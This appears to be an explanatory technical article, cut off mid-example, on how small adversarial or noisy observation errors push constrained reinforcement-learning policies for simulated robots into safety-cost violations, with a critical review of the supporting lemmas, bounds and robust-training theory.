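# Observation perturbations that drive safe reinforcement learning policies into cost violations

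## Constrained policies and the observations they act on

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy chooses actions based on what it observes, and training adjusts it to earn a high total numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, which counts safety violations such as collisions or speeding, and aims for a policy that earns as much reward as possible while keeping its expected cost within a fixed budget. The policy's observations are measurements of the world, and measurements contain errors. An observation perturbation is an error that changes the policy's input without changing the world itself. It can come from a poor sensor or from an attacker with access to the sensor's data stream.

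Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, measured how much damage a small perturbation can do. They trained a simulated four-wheeled car to drive fast down a corridor without speeding or leaving it. With accurate observations, the car's mean cost was 0.16 per episode, against a budget of 5, and its mean reward was 561. They then changed each number in the policy's input by at most 0.05 at every step, choosing the changes to maximize a learned estimate of future cost. The mean cost rose to 184 and the mean reward to 625, so someone monitoring only the reward would have thought the car was driving better. These are averages over five training runs with 50 test episodes each, and the standard deviation of the attacked cost was below 1, so a few outlier episodes cannot explain the result.

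### Reward, cost and budget

The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which goes back to Eitan Altman's work in the 1990s. At each time step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$. The policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$, usually by drawing it from a probability distribution $\pi(a|s_t)$, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$. The step yields a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$, where the cost is zero or positive and has some maximum. Adding these up over time gives the two quantities by which one judges a policy:

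$$V_r^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad V_c^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

The expectation runs over starting states and over everything random in the policy and the world. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1 (Liu and colleagues use 0.995) and makes later steps count for less. With a cost budget $\kappa$, the problem is

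$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le \kappa.$$

A policy that solves this, or comes near to solving it, is a constrained policy.

The constraint limits only the average cost. Ignoring the discount, a policy with a budget of 5 can incur a cost of 50 in one episode out of ten if the other nine incur none. Reported episode costs are also not strictly on the same scale as $\kappa$, because the formula discounts costs while experimenters mostly report plain totals per episode. At $\gamma = 0.995$, the formula weights a violation on the last step of a 200-step episode only a little over a third as much as one on the first. This difference could matter for a policy whose cost is close to the budget, but it doesn't matter for a cost of 184 against a budget of 5.

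Some people instead subtract the cost from the reward and train on a single number. Liu and colleagues object that someone must then choose by hand how much weight to give the cost, which is hard when the reward already mixes several aims, and that the combined number doesn't show whether the car was slow or unsafe. With separate signals, one can monitor each and change the budget without redesigning the reward. The opening result would also not be visible without this separation.

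### PPO-Lagrangian and the critics

The car's policy came out of PPO-Lagrangian, a common training method and the baseline in much of this literature. Its first half is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience, estimates for each action whether things turned out better or worse than the policy's average from that state, and makes the better actions more probable. It also clips each update, which limits how far the policy can profit from moving away from its previous version in one go. The second half handles the budget through a weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, which works as a price on cost:

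$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi} - \lambda\,(V_c^{\pi} - \kappa).$$

Training alternates between improving the policy with $\lambda$ held fixed and adjusting $\lambda$, which rises while the measured cost exceeds the budget and falls when the cost is below it. In the simplest versions, $\lambda$ tends to lag behind the policy's behaviour, so the cost swings above and below the budget. Gronauer (2022) reported these oscillations in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, a benchmark report, after training policies with Lagrangian methods. He also had to tune the settings separately for every task before the constraint held. Liu and colleagues use a variant that sets $\lambda$ with a PID controller, which responds to the size of the error, its accumulated history and its rate of change. The policy receives the true state at every training step, so a cost within the budget at the end of training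 shows only that the policy meets the constraint when its observations are accurate.

The cost critic $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ is a neural network that estimates the expected discounted cost if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues as usual. The reward critic $Q_r^{\pi}(s,a)$ does the same for reward. Training uses recorded steps to reduce the squared difference between each critic's estimate for the current state and action and a target, which is the cost (or reward) of this step plus $\gamma$ times the estimate for the next state and the action the policy would take there. PPO-Lagrangian does not need critics that take the action as an input, but Liu and colleagues trained them because they can guide an attack. An attacker can use $Q_c^{\pi}$ to search the allowed observations for the one that leads the policy to the action with the highest estimated cost.

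### The true state and the observation

So far the policy's input and the state of the world have been the same thing. An observation perturbation separates them. Write $\nu$ for the rule that produces the perturbed observation, whether that rule describes an attacker or a bad sensor. One step then runs as follows:

1. The world is in state $s$, and the policy receives $\tilde{s} = \nu(s)$.
2. The policy draws an action $a$ from $\pi(a|\tilde{s})$.
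3. The world moves from $s$, not from $\tilde{s}$, to the next state $s'$.
4. The reward $r(s,a,s')$ and the cost $c(s,a,s')$ follow from the true states and the action.

A perturbation can affect the cost only through the action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, illustrate this with a car that plans its route from a GPS position. The route would clear a wall from the reported position, but the car is a short distance away, where the same manoeuvre hits the wall. In the corridor task, a speed reading that is slightly too low could lead the policy to accelerate when it should not, while the simulator still counts violations using the real speed. Because the car is then moving faster, the next step starts from a worse state, even if the next observation is accurate.

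Robustness to observation perturbations is a narrower problem than robustness in general. A heavier load or a more slippery floor changes how the environment responds to an action, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a separate problem with its own theory. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists the environment, rewards, actions and the policy itself as attack targets alongside observations.

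Some limit on the perturbation is necessary, since a policy that receives arbitrary inputs can do nothing useful. The usual limit is the perturbation radius $\epsilon$. The perturbed observation must lie in the set

$$B_p^{\epsilon}(s) = \{\, s' : \|s' - s\|_p \le \epsilon \,\},$$

where the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ fixes how one measures the size of a change. Liu and colleagues use the maximum norm ($p = \infty$) in their experiments, which lets every coordinate of the observation move by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others. A radius of 0.05 therefore permits an error of 0.05 in all coordinates at once, at every step, with no requirement that the errors look like those of any real sensor. How large that is in metres or metres per second depends on how the observation vector is scaled, so a bare $\epsilon$ tells an engineer rather little.

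### The Run and Circle tasks

Most of the published measurements come from two tasks in Gronauer's Bullet-Safety-Gym, an open-source collection of simulated environments for constrained reinforcement learning. The opening example is the first of these tasks, Run, with a car as the robot, known in the literature as Car-Run.

In Run, the robot earns reward at each step for the distance by which it has come closer to a fictitious target far down the corridor, so faster driving earns more. The cost is

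$$c = \mathbf{1}(|y| > y_{\lim}) + \mathbf{1}\Big(\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2} > v_{\lim}\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The robot pays 1 for each step outside the corridor and 1 for each step above the speed limit. The corridor's boundaries are not solid, so crossing one costs something but stops nothing. An episode of Car-Run lasts 200 steps in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. A cost of 184 thus means violations on at least 92 of those steps, and on 184 of them if the car never broke both rules at once. The second reading seems the likelier one, since the reward rose and speeding is what pays.

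In Circle, the robot should travel around a circle of radius $R$ and earns

$$r = \frac{-y v_x + x v_y}{1 + \big|\sqrt{x^2+y^2} - R\big|},$$

which grows with its speed around the centre and shrinks with its distance from the line of the circle. The cost is 1 for every step with $|x| > x_{\lim}$. The safe zone is a strip narrower than the circle, so following the whole circle means leaving the strip on both sides. A constrained policy has to give up some reward there and turn back early. (Both reward formulas leave out a small term specific to each robot. The ant, for instance, gets a bonus when its feet do not collide.)

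The two tasks differ in how much reward a policy gives up to satisfy the constraint. Gronauer compared constrained policies with policies trained by a method that ignores cost. In Car-Run, the unconstrained policy exceeded the cost limit by a factor of 19.4, and the best constrained policies earned 23% of its reward. In Car-Circle, the unconstrained policy exceeded the limit by a factor of 5.5, and the best constrained policy earned 76% of its reward. Gronauer used longer episodes and looser limits than Liu and colleagues, so the figures don't carry over exactly, but a car that obeys the speed limit in Car-Run probably still gives up most of the available reward, and a larger share than in Car-Circle.

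Three robots appear in both tasks. The car is controlled by a target wheel speed and a steering angle. The drone is a quadrotor controlled by its four rotor speeds, and the ant is a four-legged walker with eight motors. In the table, the sizes of the state and action vectors come from Gronauer, and the other columns come from Liu and colleagues.

| Robot | Numbers in the body state | Numbers in the action | Steps per episode, Run | Steps per episode, Circle | Perturbation radius |
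|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 7 | 2 | 200 | 300 | 0.05 |
| Drone | 17 | 4 | 100 | 300 | 0.025 |
| Ant | 33 | 8 | 200 | 300 | 0.025 |

Liu and colleagues set a cost limit of 5 for every task. They gave the car the larger radius because its tasks are simpler and easier to train. Because episodes differ in length, an episode cost of 80 means the drone is violating the constraint almost continuously in Run but much less often in Circle.

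These problems are small and simple. The robot's input is a short list of physical quantities with no camera images, and a violation occurs when a coordinate crosses a limit. The problems are good for testing whether an effect exists, but less useful for estimating how large it would be on a machine with redundant sensors and a filter between the sensors and the policy.

### From attacks on reward to attacks on cost

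The study of perturbed observations began with video games. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, took agents that play four Atari games from screen images and changed the brightness of each pixel slightly, in the direction that most disturbed the choice of action. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 per pixel was often enough to cut the score by half or more, though a change that small is lost when the image is stored in the ordinary 8-bit format. Kos (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found the same weakness in an agent that plays Pong. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues formalised the problem as the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which is the four-step scheme above with an adversary that tries to minimise the total reward. All of this work measured harm as lost reward, but an attack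 that lowers a constrained policy's reward can leave its safety constraint intact. When Liu and colleagues ran a reward-minimising attack on the Car-Run policy, its reward fell to 497 and its cost to zero. Their paper, posted in 2022 and published at ICLR in 2023, presents itself as pioneering work on observation attacks against the safety constraint. Their two attacks, one that maximises cost and one that maximises reward, have since become standard. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both as baselines for attacks on teams of agents. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) also aims to raise the true episode cost, using a cost score learned from demonstrations. As a defence, *TCRL* (2026) trains constrained policies against perturbations that are correlated from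 one step to the next.

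## Why small observation errors break safety before they reduce reward

In both Run and Circle, the robot can earn more reward by breaking the rules. Liu and colleagues argue that a constrained policy therefore passes up reward it could easily get, and that a small error in its observations can be enough to make it take that reward and incur the cost. They support this with two lemmas about the best possible constrained policy and two bounds on the damage an attack can do. However, the lemmas describe a policy that uses exactly its full cost budget, and most of the policies in their experiments used rather little of theirs.

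### Policies that earn more than the budget allows

Liu and colleagues classify policies by their expected reward $V_r^{\pi}$ and expected cost $V_c^{\pi}$. A policy is feasible if $V_c^{\pi} \le \kappa$. It is optimal, written $\pi^*$, if it is feasible and no other feasible policy has a higher expected reward. It is tempting if it has a higher expected reward than the optimal policy, so that $V_r^{\pi} > V_r^{\pi^*}$. A problem is tempting if it has at least one tempting policy.

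Their Lemma 1 shows that every tempting policy exceeds the budget. A tempting policy earns more reward than $\pi^*$, and $\pi^*$ by definition earns the most reward of any policy within the budget.

By definition, a tempting policy earns more reward than the best policy within the cost budget, so it must exceed the budget. This matters for attacks because a policy combined with a perturbation rule is itself a policy, which draws its action from $\pi(a|\nu(s))$ in the true state $s$. If a perturbation raises the reward of an optimal policy at all, the combination is tempting and must exceed the budget. The maximum-reward attack relies on this, so the attacker doesn't need to know what counts as a violation.

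Lemma 1 leaves open how far over the budget such a policy must go. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove a result that fills the gap. If reward and cost are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, the constrained problem has the same value as the Lagrangian problem with the best weight $\lambda^*$. It follows that every policy satisfies

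$$V_r^{\pi} - \lambda^*(V_c^{\pi} - \kappa) \le V_r^{\pi^*}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad V_c^{\pi} - \kappa \ge \frac{V_r^{\pi} - V_r^{\pi^*}}{\lambda^*}$$

whenever $\lambda^*$ is positive. The weight is the price of cost at the optimum, in reward per unit of cost. If it is 2, an attack that raises the optimal policy's reward by 20 must take its cost at least 10 above the budget.

If an attack raises an optimal policy's reward, it must push the cost over the budget, but an attack can also raise the cost while the reward falls. The policy must be optimal because one that earns less reward than its budget allows can gain from a perturbation without violating the constraint. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, one adversarially trained Car-Run policy earned a reward of 506 with accurate observations and 553 under the maximum-cost attack, while its mean cost stayed at zero. The policy without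 adversarial training had shown that about 561 was possible within the budget.

### Why an optimal policy spends its whole budget

Lemma 2 is that the optimal policy of a tempting problem has an expected cost of exactly $\kappa$. The proof mixes two policies. Take a budget of 10, and suppose someone proposes as optimal a safe policy with an expected cost of 4 and an expected reward of 100. A tempting policy with a cost of 34 and a reward of 160 also exists. Before each episode, toss a weighted coin that selects the tempting policy with probability $\alpha$, then run the selected policy until the episode ends. The weight that uses up the budget is

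$$\alpha = \frac{10 - 4}{34 - 4} = 0.2,$$

and the mixture has

$$\text{cost} = 0.2 \times 34 + 0.8 \times 4 = 10, \qquad \text{reward} = 0.2 \times 160 + 0.8 \times 100 = 112.$$

The mixture is within the budget and earns 12 more than the safe policy, so the safe policy was not optimal. Mixing in a tempting policy, if one exists, can likewise improve any policy that leaves part of its budget unused.

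The lemma holds in expectation, not for each episode. In the example, four in five episodes have an average cost of 4 and the rest have an average cost of 34, so there may be no episode with a cost of 10.

The mixture is also not a policy of the form $\pi(a|s)$, because it has to keep the result of the coin toss for the whole episode. Liu and colleagues therefore prove the lemma in an enlarged policy space, where the policy has an extra variable that stores this result. They add that the enlargement is often unnecessary, since in most environments the attainable pairs of reward and cost form a connected set, and some ordinary policy then has a cost of exactly $\kappa$. This argument is incomplete, because that policy might earn less reward than one with a lower cost, and the optimum would then still lie inside the budget.

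The argument requires the attainable pairs of reward and cost to form a convex set, meaning that if two pairs are attainable, so is every point on the straight line between them. Paternain and colleagues use this property for the class of all randomised policies. They describe a policy by its occupation measure, which gives the discounted share of time it spends in each combination of state and action. Reward and cost are both averages over this measure, and the attainable measures form a convex set. A single policy can therefore reproduce the mixture without any memory. In each state, it acts like the tempting policy with a probability equal to the tempting policy's share of the mixture's discounted visits to that state. Convexity also makes the best attainable reward a concave function of the budget, so each additional unit of budget adds at most as much reward as the one before.

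*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) relies on a theorem that the attainable pairs for policies that do not randomise also form a convex set in non-atomic problems, where no single state ever has a positive probability of coming next. A simulator that computes one next state for each action doesn't meet this condition.

Trained policies are more limited than either class. The policies that Liu and colleagues attacked draw their actions from a Gaussian with a single mean, so they cannot alternate between hard braking and hard acceleration without also choosing actions in between. Lemma 2 therefore describes an ideal that PPO-Lagrangian can only approximate.

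### Closeness to the budget and closeness to the unsafe region

Liu and colleagues conclude from Lemma 2 that an optimal policy is vulnerable because it is on the safety boundary. Being near that boundary can mean two things. The policy's average cost over many episodes can be close to the budget, so that the gap $\kappa - V_c^{\pi}$ is small, or the robot's state at a given moment can be close to the unsafe region, as when a car's speed is just under the speed limit. A car that always drives at 1.49 under a limit of 1.5 has a cost of zero and its whole budget left, but it is always very close to the unsafe region. A car that speeds on five steps of each episode and drives slowly for the rest uses up a budget of 5, but it is far from the limit for most of the episode.

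Lemma 2 concerns only closeness to the budget, and the published results make it possible to check whether this kind was present. With accurate observations and a cost limit of 5, the mean costs in Run were 0.16 for the car, 0.0 for the drone and 1.3 for the ant. In Circle they were 1.32, 4.55 and 4.47. Four of the six sets of policies therefore used about a quarter of the budget or less, and only the drone and the ant in Circle came near it. (Discounting would only make these costs smaller.)

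Closeness to the budget explains little of the largest cost increases. A policy that has used its whole budget is only 5 units closer to a violation than one that has used none of it. That difference matters when an attack adds 3 to the cost, but it explains almost nothing when an attack adds 184. Comparing the robots also counts against this explanation, though only weakly, because their tasks differ too. If closeness to the budget were the cause, the drone and the ant in Circle should have been the most fragile. Under the maximum-cost attack, however, the drone in Run, which had used none of its budget, incurred a cost of 79 in a 100-step episode, while the ant in Circle incurred 67 in 300 steps.

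Lemma 2 implies that there was reward to gain from the budget that training left unused, and the mixing argument gives an estimate of how much. The attacked Car-Run policy, with its cost of 184 and reward of 625, can serve as the tempting policy. Mixing it with the clean policy at a weight of 0.026, or about one episode in 38, raises the cost from 0.16 to the budget of 5 and earns about 1.7 more than the clean policy's 561. The clean policy was therefore not optimal, but its shortfall was roughly 0.3%, not much more than the standard deviation of its reward (1.1). Better mixtures may exist, so the true shortfall could be somewhat larger. Still, a training method has little to gain from the unused budget in this task, and it can easily end up with a cost near zero.

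Closeness to the unsafe region fits these results much better. In Run, driving faster earns more reward and incurs no cost up to the speed limit, so a well-trained car drives just below the limit, whatever its budget. Temptation is still part of the explanation because it draws the policy towards this limit in the state space, but the policy can stay just inside the limit without using any of its budget.

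The asymmetry then arises because speed errors can cancel out in the reward but not in the cost, which increases by 1 on each step above the limit and does not decrease on steps below it. Suppose the car holds a speed of 1.45 under a limit of 1.5, and observation errors make it drive 0.1 too fast on half of its 200 steps and 0.1 too slow on the other half. Its average speed is unchanged and its reward stays roughly the same, but it drives at 1.55 on 100 steps, so its cost is 100. At a speed of 1.35, the same errors would cause no violations, and the car would cover about 7% less distance.

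This can happen without an attacker. Liu and colleagues also added uniform random noise of the same radius to the observations. In Run, the car's mean cost rose to 16.7, more than three times its budget, while its reward fell by 1.5%. The noise also pushed cost over budget in both drone tasks and the other car task, but not for the ant.

A comparison between training methods also suggests that policies are safer under attack when they drive further below the speed limit. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* includes Car-Run policies trained with FOCOPS, another method for training under a cost budget. These policies drove more slowly than the PPO-Lagrangian policy, with returns of 721 to 794 against 853, and had zero cost under attack up to a radius of 0.10. If the faster car was driving just under the limit of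 1.5, those returns put the slower cars very roughly 0.1 to 0.2 below the limit. At a radius of 0.20, their cost rose to between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the faster car. The FOCOPS policies of Liu and colleagues, which earned 9% less than their PPO-Lagrangian policies, did worse, with a cost of 27 at a radius of only 0.05, though this was still far below the PPO-Lagrangian cost of 184. Policies from different training methods can also differ in ways other than speed, such as how sharply they react to a change of input, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance from the limit.

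Liu and colleagues also tested the idea by restricting the action-difference attack to the tenth of states with the highest estimated future cost. For the car, perturbing fewer observations caused more violations, raising the cost from 0.04 to 3.7 in Run and from 4.9 to 21.9 in Circle. They describe the restricted attack as generally more effective, but for the drone in Run it was less effective, with a cost of 1.8 compared with 48 when the attack covered all states. The drone may get from a calm state into an unsafe one so quickly that its current risk is a poor guide to when to attack.

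### Bounds on the cost of an attack

Theorems 2 and 3 of the same paper limit the cost that a bounded perturbation can cause. They measure the policy's reaction to a changed observation by the total variation distance $D_{TV}$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. It is 0 if the policy acts identically on both observations and 1 if it has no action in common between them. Liu and colleagues assume that the policy is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that

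$$D_{TV}\big[\pi(\cdot|s'),\, \pi(\cdot|s)\big] \le L\,\|s'-s\|_p.$$

A policy with a small $L$ is smooth, meaning its action probabilities change little when the observation changes. An attacker with a perturbation radius of $\epsilon$ can shift at most $L\epsilon$ of the probability from some actions to others.

Theorem 2 covers a perturbation at one step, in state $s$, with accurate observations from then on:

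$$\text{added cost} \;\le\; 2L\epsilon\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $C_m$ is the maximum cost of a step, and $p_s$ is the probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step if the policy takes the most dangerous action available. The term $p_s C_m$ covers the cost of the next step. The other term covers everything later, and it allows for the maximum cost at every remaining step. For $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$, $C_m = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p_s = 0.1$, the bound is

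$$2 \times 0.05 \times (0.1 + 99) \approx 9.9.$$

Liu and colleagues interpret the factor $p_s$ as a reason for a policy to stay far from unsafe states. The advice is sound, but reducing $p_s$ from 0.1 to zero lowers the bound only from 9.91 to 9.90, because the 99 in the formula is so much larger than $p_s$. In practice, a robot that is far from danger and takes one wrong action will usually recover at the next accurate observation. The proof does not account for this recovery, so the bound omits most of the benefit of keeping a distance.

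Theorem 3 covers perturbations at every step. Write $B$ for the bound of Theorem 2 in the worst state, where $p_s$ is largest. For a policy that meets its budget with accurate observations and is $L$-Lipschitz everywhere,

$$V_c^{\pi\circ\nu} - \kappa \;\le\; \frac{B}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $\pi\circ\nu$ is the policy acting on perturbed observations. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective number of steps in an episode, and the second term in the bracket allows for the fact that the attacked policy also visits different states. With the same inputs and a largest $p_s$ of 0.1, $B$ is 9.91 and the bound on the amount above the budget is

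$$9.91 \times 100 \times (1 + 19.8) \approx 20{,}600.$$

The discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed $C_m/(1-\gamma) = 100$, even if the robot violates the constraint at every step. The theorem is correct, but its bound is above this maximum, so it rules out nothing here. With the discount of 0.995 used in the experiments, the bound grows to about 162,000, while the maximum is 200. Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because it shrinks to $\kappa$ when $\epsilon$ or $L$ goes to zero. This shows that the bound is right when there is no attack, which is a much weaker property than being close to the true cost under attack.

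Some of the excess comes from an error in the last line of the proof, which has a factor of 4 where the line before it supports only 2. Correcting this lowers the bound from 20,600 to about 10,800. A lemma of Paternain and colleagues, on how far a small difference between two policies can shift the occupation measure, lowers it to 1,000. A direct argument shows that the added cost is at most 84 out of 100. While the attacked and unattacked robots are in the same state, one can match their random draws so that they take the same action with a probability of at least 0.95. The argument then assumes the maximum cost from their first disagreement onwards. In an environment where one wrong action leads to permanent violation, the added cost would reach 84, so no bound that uses only $L$, $\epsilon$, $C_m$ and $\gamma$ can be lower. A useful guarantee at long horizons also needs information about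 whether the robot can recover.

The theorem gives a tighter bound at short horizons. With a discount of 0.5, a horizon of about two steps, the same inputs limit the cost to at most 0.26 above the budget, out of a possible total of 2. With a discount of 0.99, Theorem 3 guarantees an excess below 1 only if $L\epsilon$ is at most about 0.00005, a thousandth of the value in the example.

The value $L = 1$ is itself only an illustration, and for some policies it is optimistic. Zhang and colleagues show that for two Gaussian policies with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the total variation distance is proportional to the shift of the mean divided by $\sigma$, as long as the shift is small. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) takes a similar route, through an inequality that limits total variation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,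 another measure of the difference between two distributions. For a policy whose mean action moves by at most $\ell$ per unit of change in the observation, this gives

$$D_{TV} \le \frac{\ell\,\epsilon}{2\sigma}.$$

With $\ell = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, a standard deviation of 0.1 limits $D_{TV}$ to 0.25. A standard deviation of 0.01 gives a limit of 2.5, which is useless because $D_{TV}$ never exceeds 1. A nearly deterministic policy can therefore look extremely unsmooth by this measure even though its action has moved by only 0.05. Total variation depends on whether the actions differ but not on the size of the difference, which is what matters for steering angles and motor speeds.

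The bounds also don't explain why safety fails before reward. Zhang and colleagues proved the same kind of bound for lost reward,

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, \max D_{TV},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward of a step in absolute value. With a maximum reward of 1 and the inputs above, it allows a loss of about 990. On paper, an attacker can do enormous damage to reward and cost alike. What the theorems do provide is a list of the quantities that matter: how smooth the policy is, how large the errors are and, with a weight that is far too small, how far the policy stays from danger. They are no basis for certifying a policy that runs for hundreds of steps.

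### Tasks where the asymmetry should be absent

In a problem without tempting policies, the optimal policy already earns the highest reward any policy can earn, so no perturbation can raise it. Because costs add up over an episode, the budget would have to be at least $C_m/(1-\gamma)$, where $C_m$ is the maximum cost of a single step, to make every policy feasible. Liu and colleagues write that a budget above $C_m$ is enough to guarantee that there are no tempting policies, but in their own Car-Run task a step costs at most 2, the budget is 5, and speeding still earns more reward. A problem with a much smaller budget can also have no tempting policies if the most rewarding behaviour happens to be safe.

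Even when violating a constraint earns no extra reward, cost can rise well before reward falls if the policy operates close to the unsafe region. For example, a warehouse robot's shortest permitted route might run along the edge of a marked no-go zone. Cutting through the zone would save no time, but a position error of a few centimetres will still take the robot over the line on some trips, while hardly changing their length.

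A wide enough margin keeps the robot's true state further from the unsafe region than the errors can push it, so a perturbation should reduce performance first, if it has any effect. The width needed depends on the machine as well as on $\epsilon$. A car that holds its speed by feedback and reads it 0.05 too low will settle at about 0.05 too fast. On a less stable machine, the same error could grow over several steps before the policy corrects it.

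The asymmetry should also weaken when earning the reward takes as much precision as staying safe. In Run, a car that drifts sideways still collects reward for moving forward. In Circle, errors that push the robot out of the safe strip often take it off the circle too, which lowers its reward. Under the maximum-cost attack of Liu and colleagues, the car's reward in Circle fell from 447 to 248 and the drone's from 707 to 153. The drone also has to stay in the air to earn anything. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* reports that, under another attack on a drone in Circle, 4% of episodes ended early at a radius of 0.01 and 94% at 0.20.

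## Specifying the observation errors to defend against

A policy can only be robust against a stated set of observation errors. If the set is too small, ordinary sensor errors may push the policy over its cost budget. If the set is too large, there may be no useful policy that stays within the budget.

### A budget that must hold for every adversary

The state-adversarial model of Zhang and colleagues gives each true state $s$ a set $B(s)$ of observations that the policy might receive instead of $s$. An adversary is any rule $\nu$ that picks $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$. Liu and colleagues add the cost budget and write the robust problem as

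$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi\circ\nu} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi\circ\nu} \le \kappa \quad \text{for all } \nu.$$

The constraint requires the expected cost to stay within $\kappa$ even under the most damaging adversary. If $B(s)$ contains only $s$, this is the ordinary constrained problem.

The objective is less clear, because the formula does not specify which adversary applies to the reward. Liu and colleagues train with the same attacker for reward and cost. Someone who expects large sensor errors to be rare might prefer to maximise the reward without perturbations, while someone who wants a guarantee on reward would maximise the lowest reward over all adversaries. These choices can favour different policies under the same constraint.

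Enlarging $B(s)$ never makes the constraint easier to satisfy. A policy that meets the budget for every adversary in a large set also meets it for those in any subset, so specifying a larger set than necessary is safe but can reduce reward.

### The worst adversary for a fixed policy

For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the adversary's actions are observations. In true state $s$, the adversary chooses an observation $\tilde{s}$ from $B(s)$. The policy reacts to it and the world moves on, so the probability of the next state is

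$$\hat{p}(s'|s,\tilde{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a|\tilde{s})\, p(s'|s,a).$$

The adversary's payoff for the step is the expected cost, and its total discounted payoff is $V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}$.

An ordinary discounted problem with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal rule that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. It follows that a deterministic maximum-cost adversary exists, and that no randomised adversary causes a higher expected cost. This is Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues, who prove the same for the adversary that maximises reward. (With continuous states, the argument also needs some continuity conditions.)

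The theorem also covers noise, because a sensor whose errors always stay within $B(s)$ is a randomised adversary. The policy's expected cost under such an adversary cannot exceed its expected cost under the worst deterministic one. An engineer who has shown that the policy is safe in the worst case therefore doesn't need to know how the errors are distributed within $B(s)$. This holds even if errors depend on earlier errors, since an adversary gains no advantage from remembering the past in an ordinary Markov decision process.

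All this assumes that the policy has no memory. If the policy is a recurrent network, or receives the last few observations together, a false observation can also affect its later actions. The adversary's state then has to include the policy's memory, and a rule $\nu(s)$ that depends only on the true state can miss the worst case.

### The worst-case cost operator

The worst-case cost from each state satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the cost from now on through the cost from the next step on. For any estimate $V$ of these costs, the worst-case operator produces a new estimate:

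$$(\mathcal{T}_c^* V)(s) = \max_{\tilde{s}\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\tilde{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\big[c(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Liu and colleagues prove that the operator is a contraction, which means that applying it to two estimates multiplies the largest difference between them by at most $\gamma$. The true worst-case cost is therefore the only function that the operator leaves unchanged, and repeated application converges to it from any starting estimate. With $\gamma = 0.995$ and a maximum step cost of 1, the initial error can be as large as 200, and about 1,060 applications are enough to bring it below 1.

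The guarantee concerns the evaluation of one fixed policy. It doesn't show that the policy's worst-case cost is within the budget, or that training will find a policy that meets the budget in the worst case. Liu and colleagues treat contraction as a crucial guarantee for the success of adversarial training, but the policy keeps changing during training, and evaluating each version accurately doesn't guarantee that the final one is safe.

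The guarantee also assumes exact averages, a separate stored value for every state and the true maximum over $B(s)$. None of these assumptions holds with neural networks. The maximum is the most worrying part, because a search that misses the worst observation gives an estimate that is too low, which makes the policy look safer than it is.

The attacks people run also differ from the one the theorem requires. Liu and colleagues conclude that a policy that stays within the cost budget under their maximum-cost attacker does so under every adversary of the same radius. This holds if the attacker is the exact worst adversary. However, the attacker in their proof chooses the observation with the highest value of $Q_c^{\pi}$, the cost critic of the unattacked policy, which assumes accurate observations from the next step on. The fixed-point argument requires the critic of the policy under attack.

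The difference can matter a great deal. Suppose a car drives at 1.40 under a speed limit of 1.50. Each false observation makes it 0.05 faster, and one accurate observation returns it to 1.40. Three false observations in a row take the car to 1.55, which breaks the limit. But a single one at 1.40 causes no violation, so an attacker guided by $Q_c^{\pi}$ has no reason to use it and may never start the sequence. The exact worst adversary would keep the car above the limit for most of the episode.

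### Why there may be no single best policy

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic, memoryless policy is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can fail when an adversary chooses the observations. In some problems, every deterministic policy does worse than a particular randomised policy from at least one state. In some, no memoryless policy, randomised or not, is best from every state.

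A one-step example shows why. A robot approaches an obstacle that is either on the left of its path (state L) or on the right (state R). If it steers away from the obstacle, it earns a reward of 1. If it steers towards the obstacle, it collides, at a cost of 1 and with no reward. The sensor errors are large enough that the adversary can report either state in both cases. Let the policy steer right with probability $p$ when it observes L and $q$ when it observes R. The adversary picks the more harmful observation each time, so the robot's expected reward is

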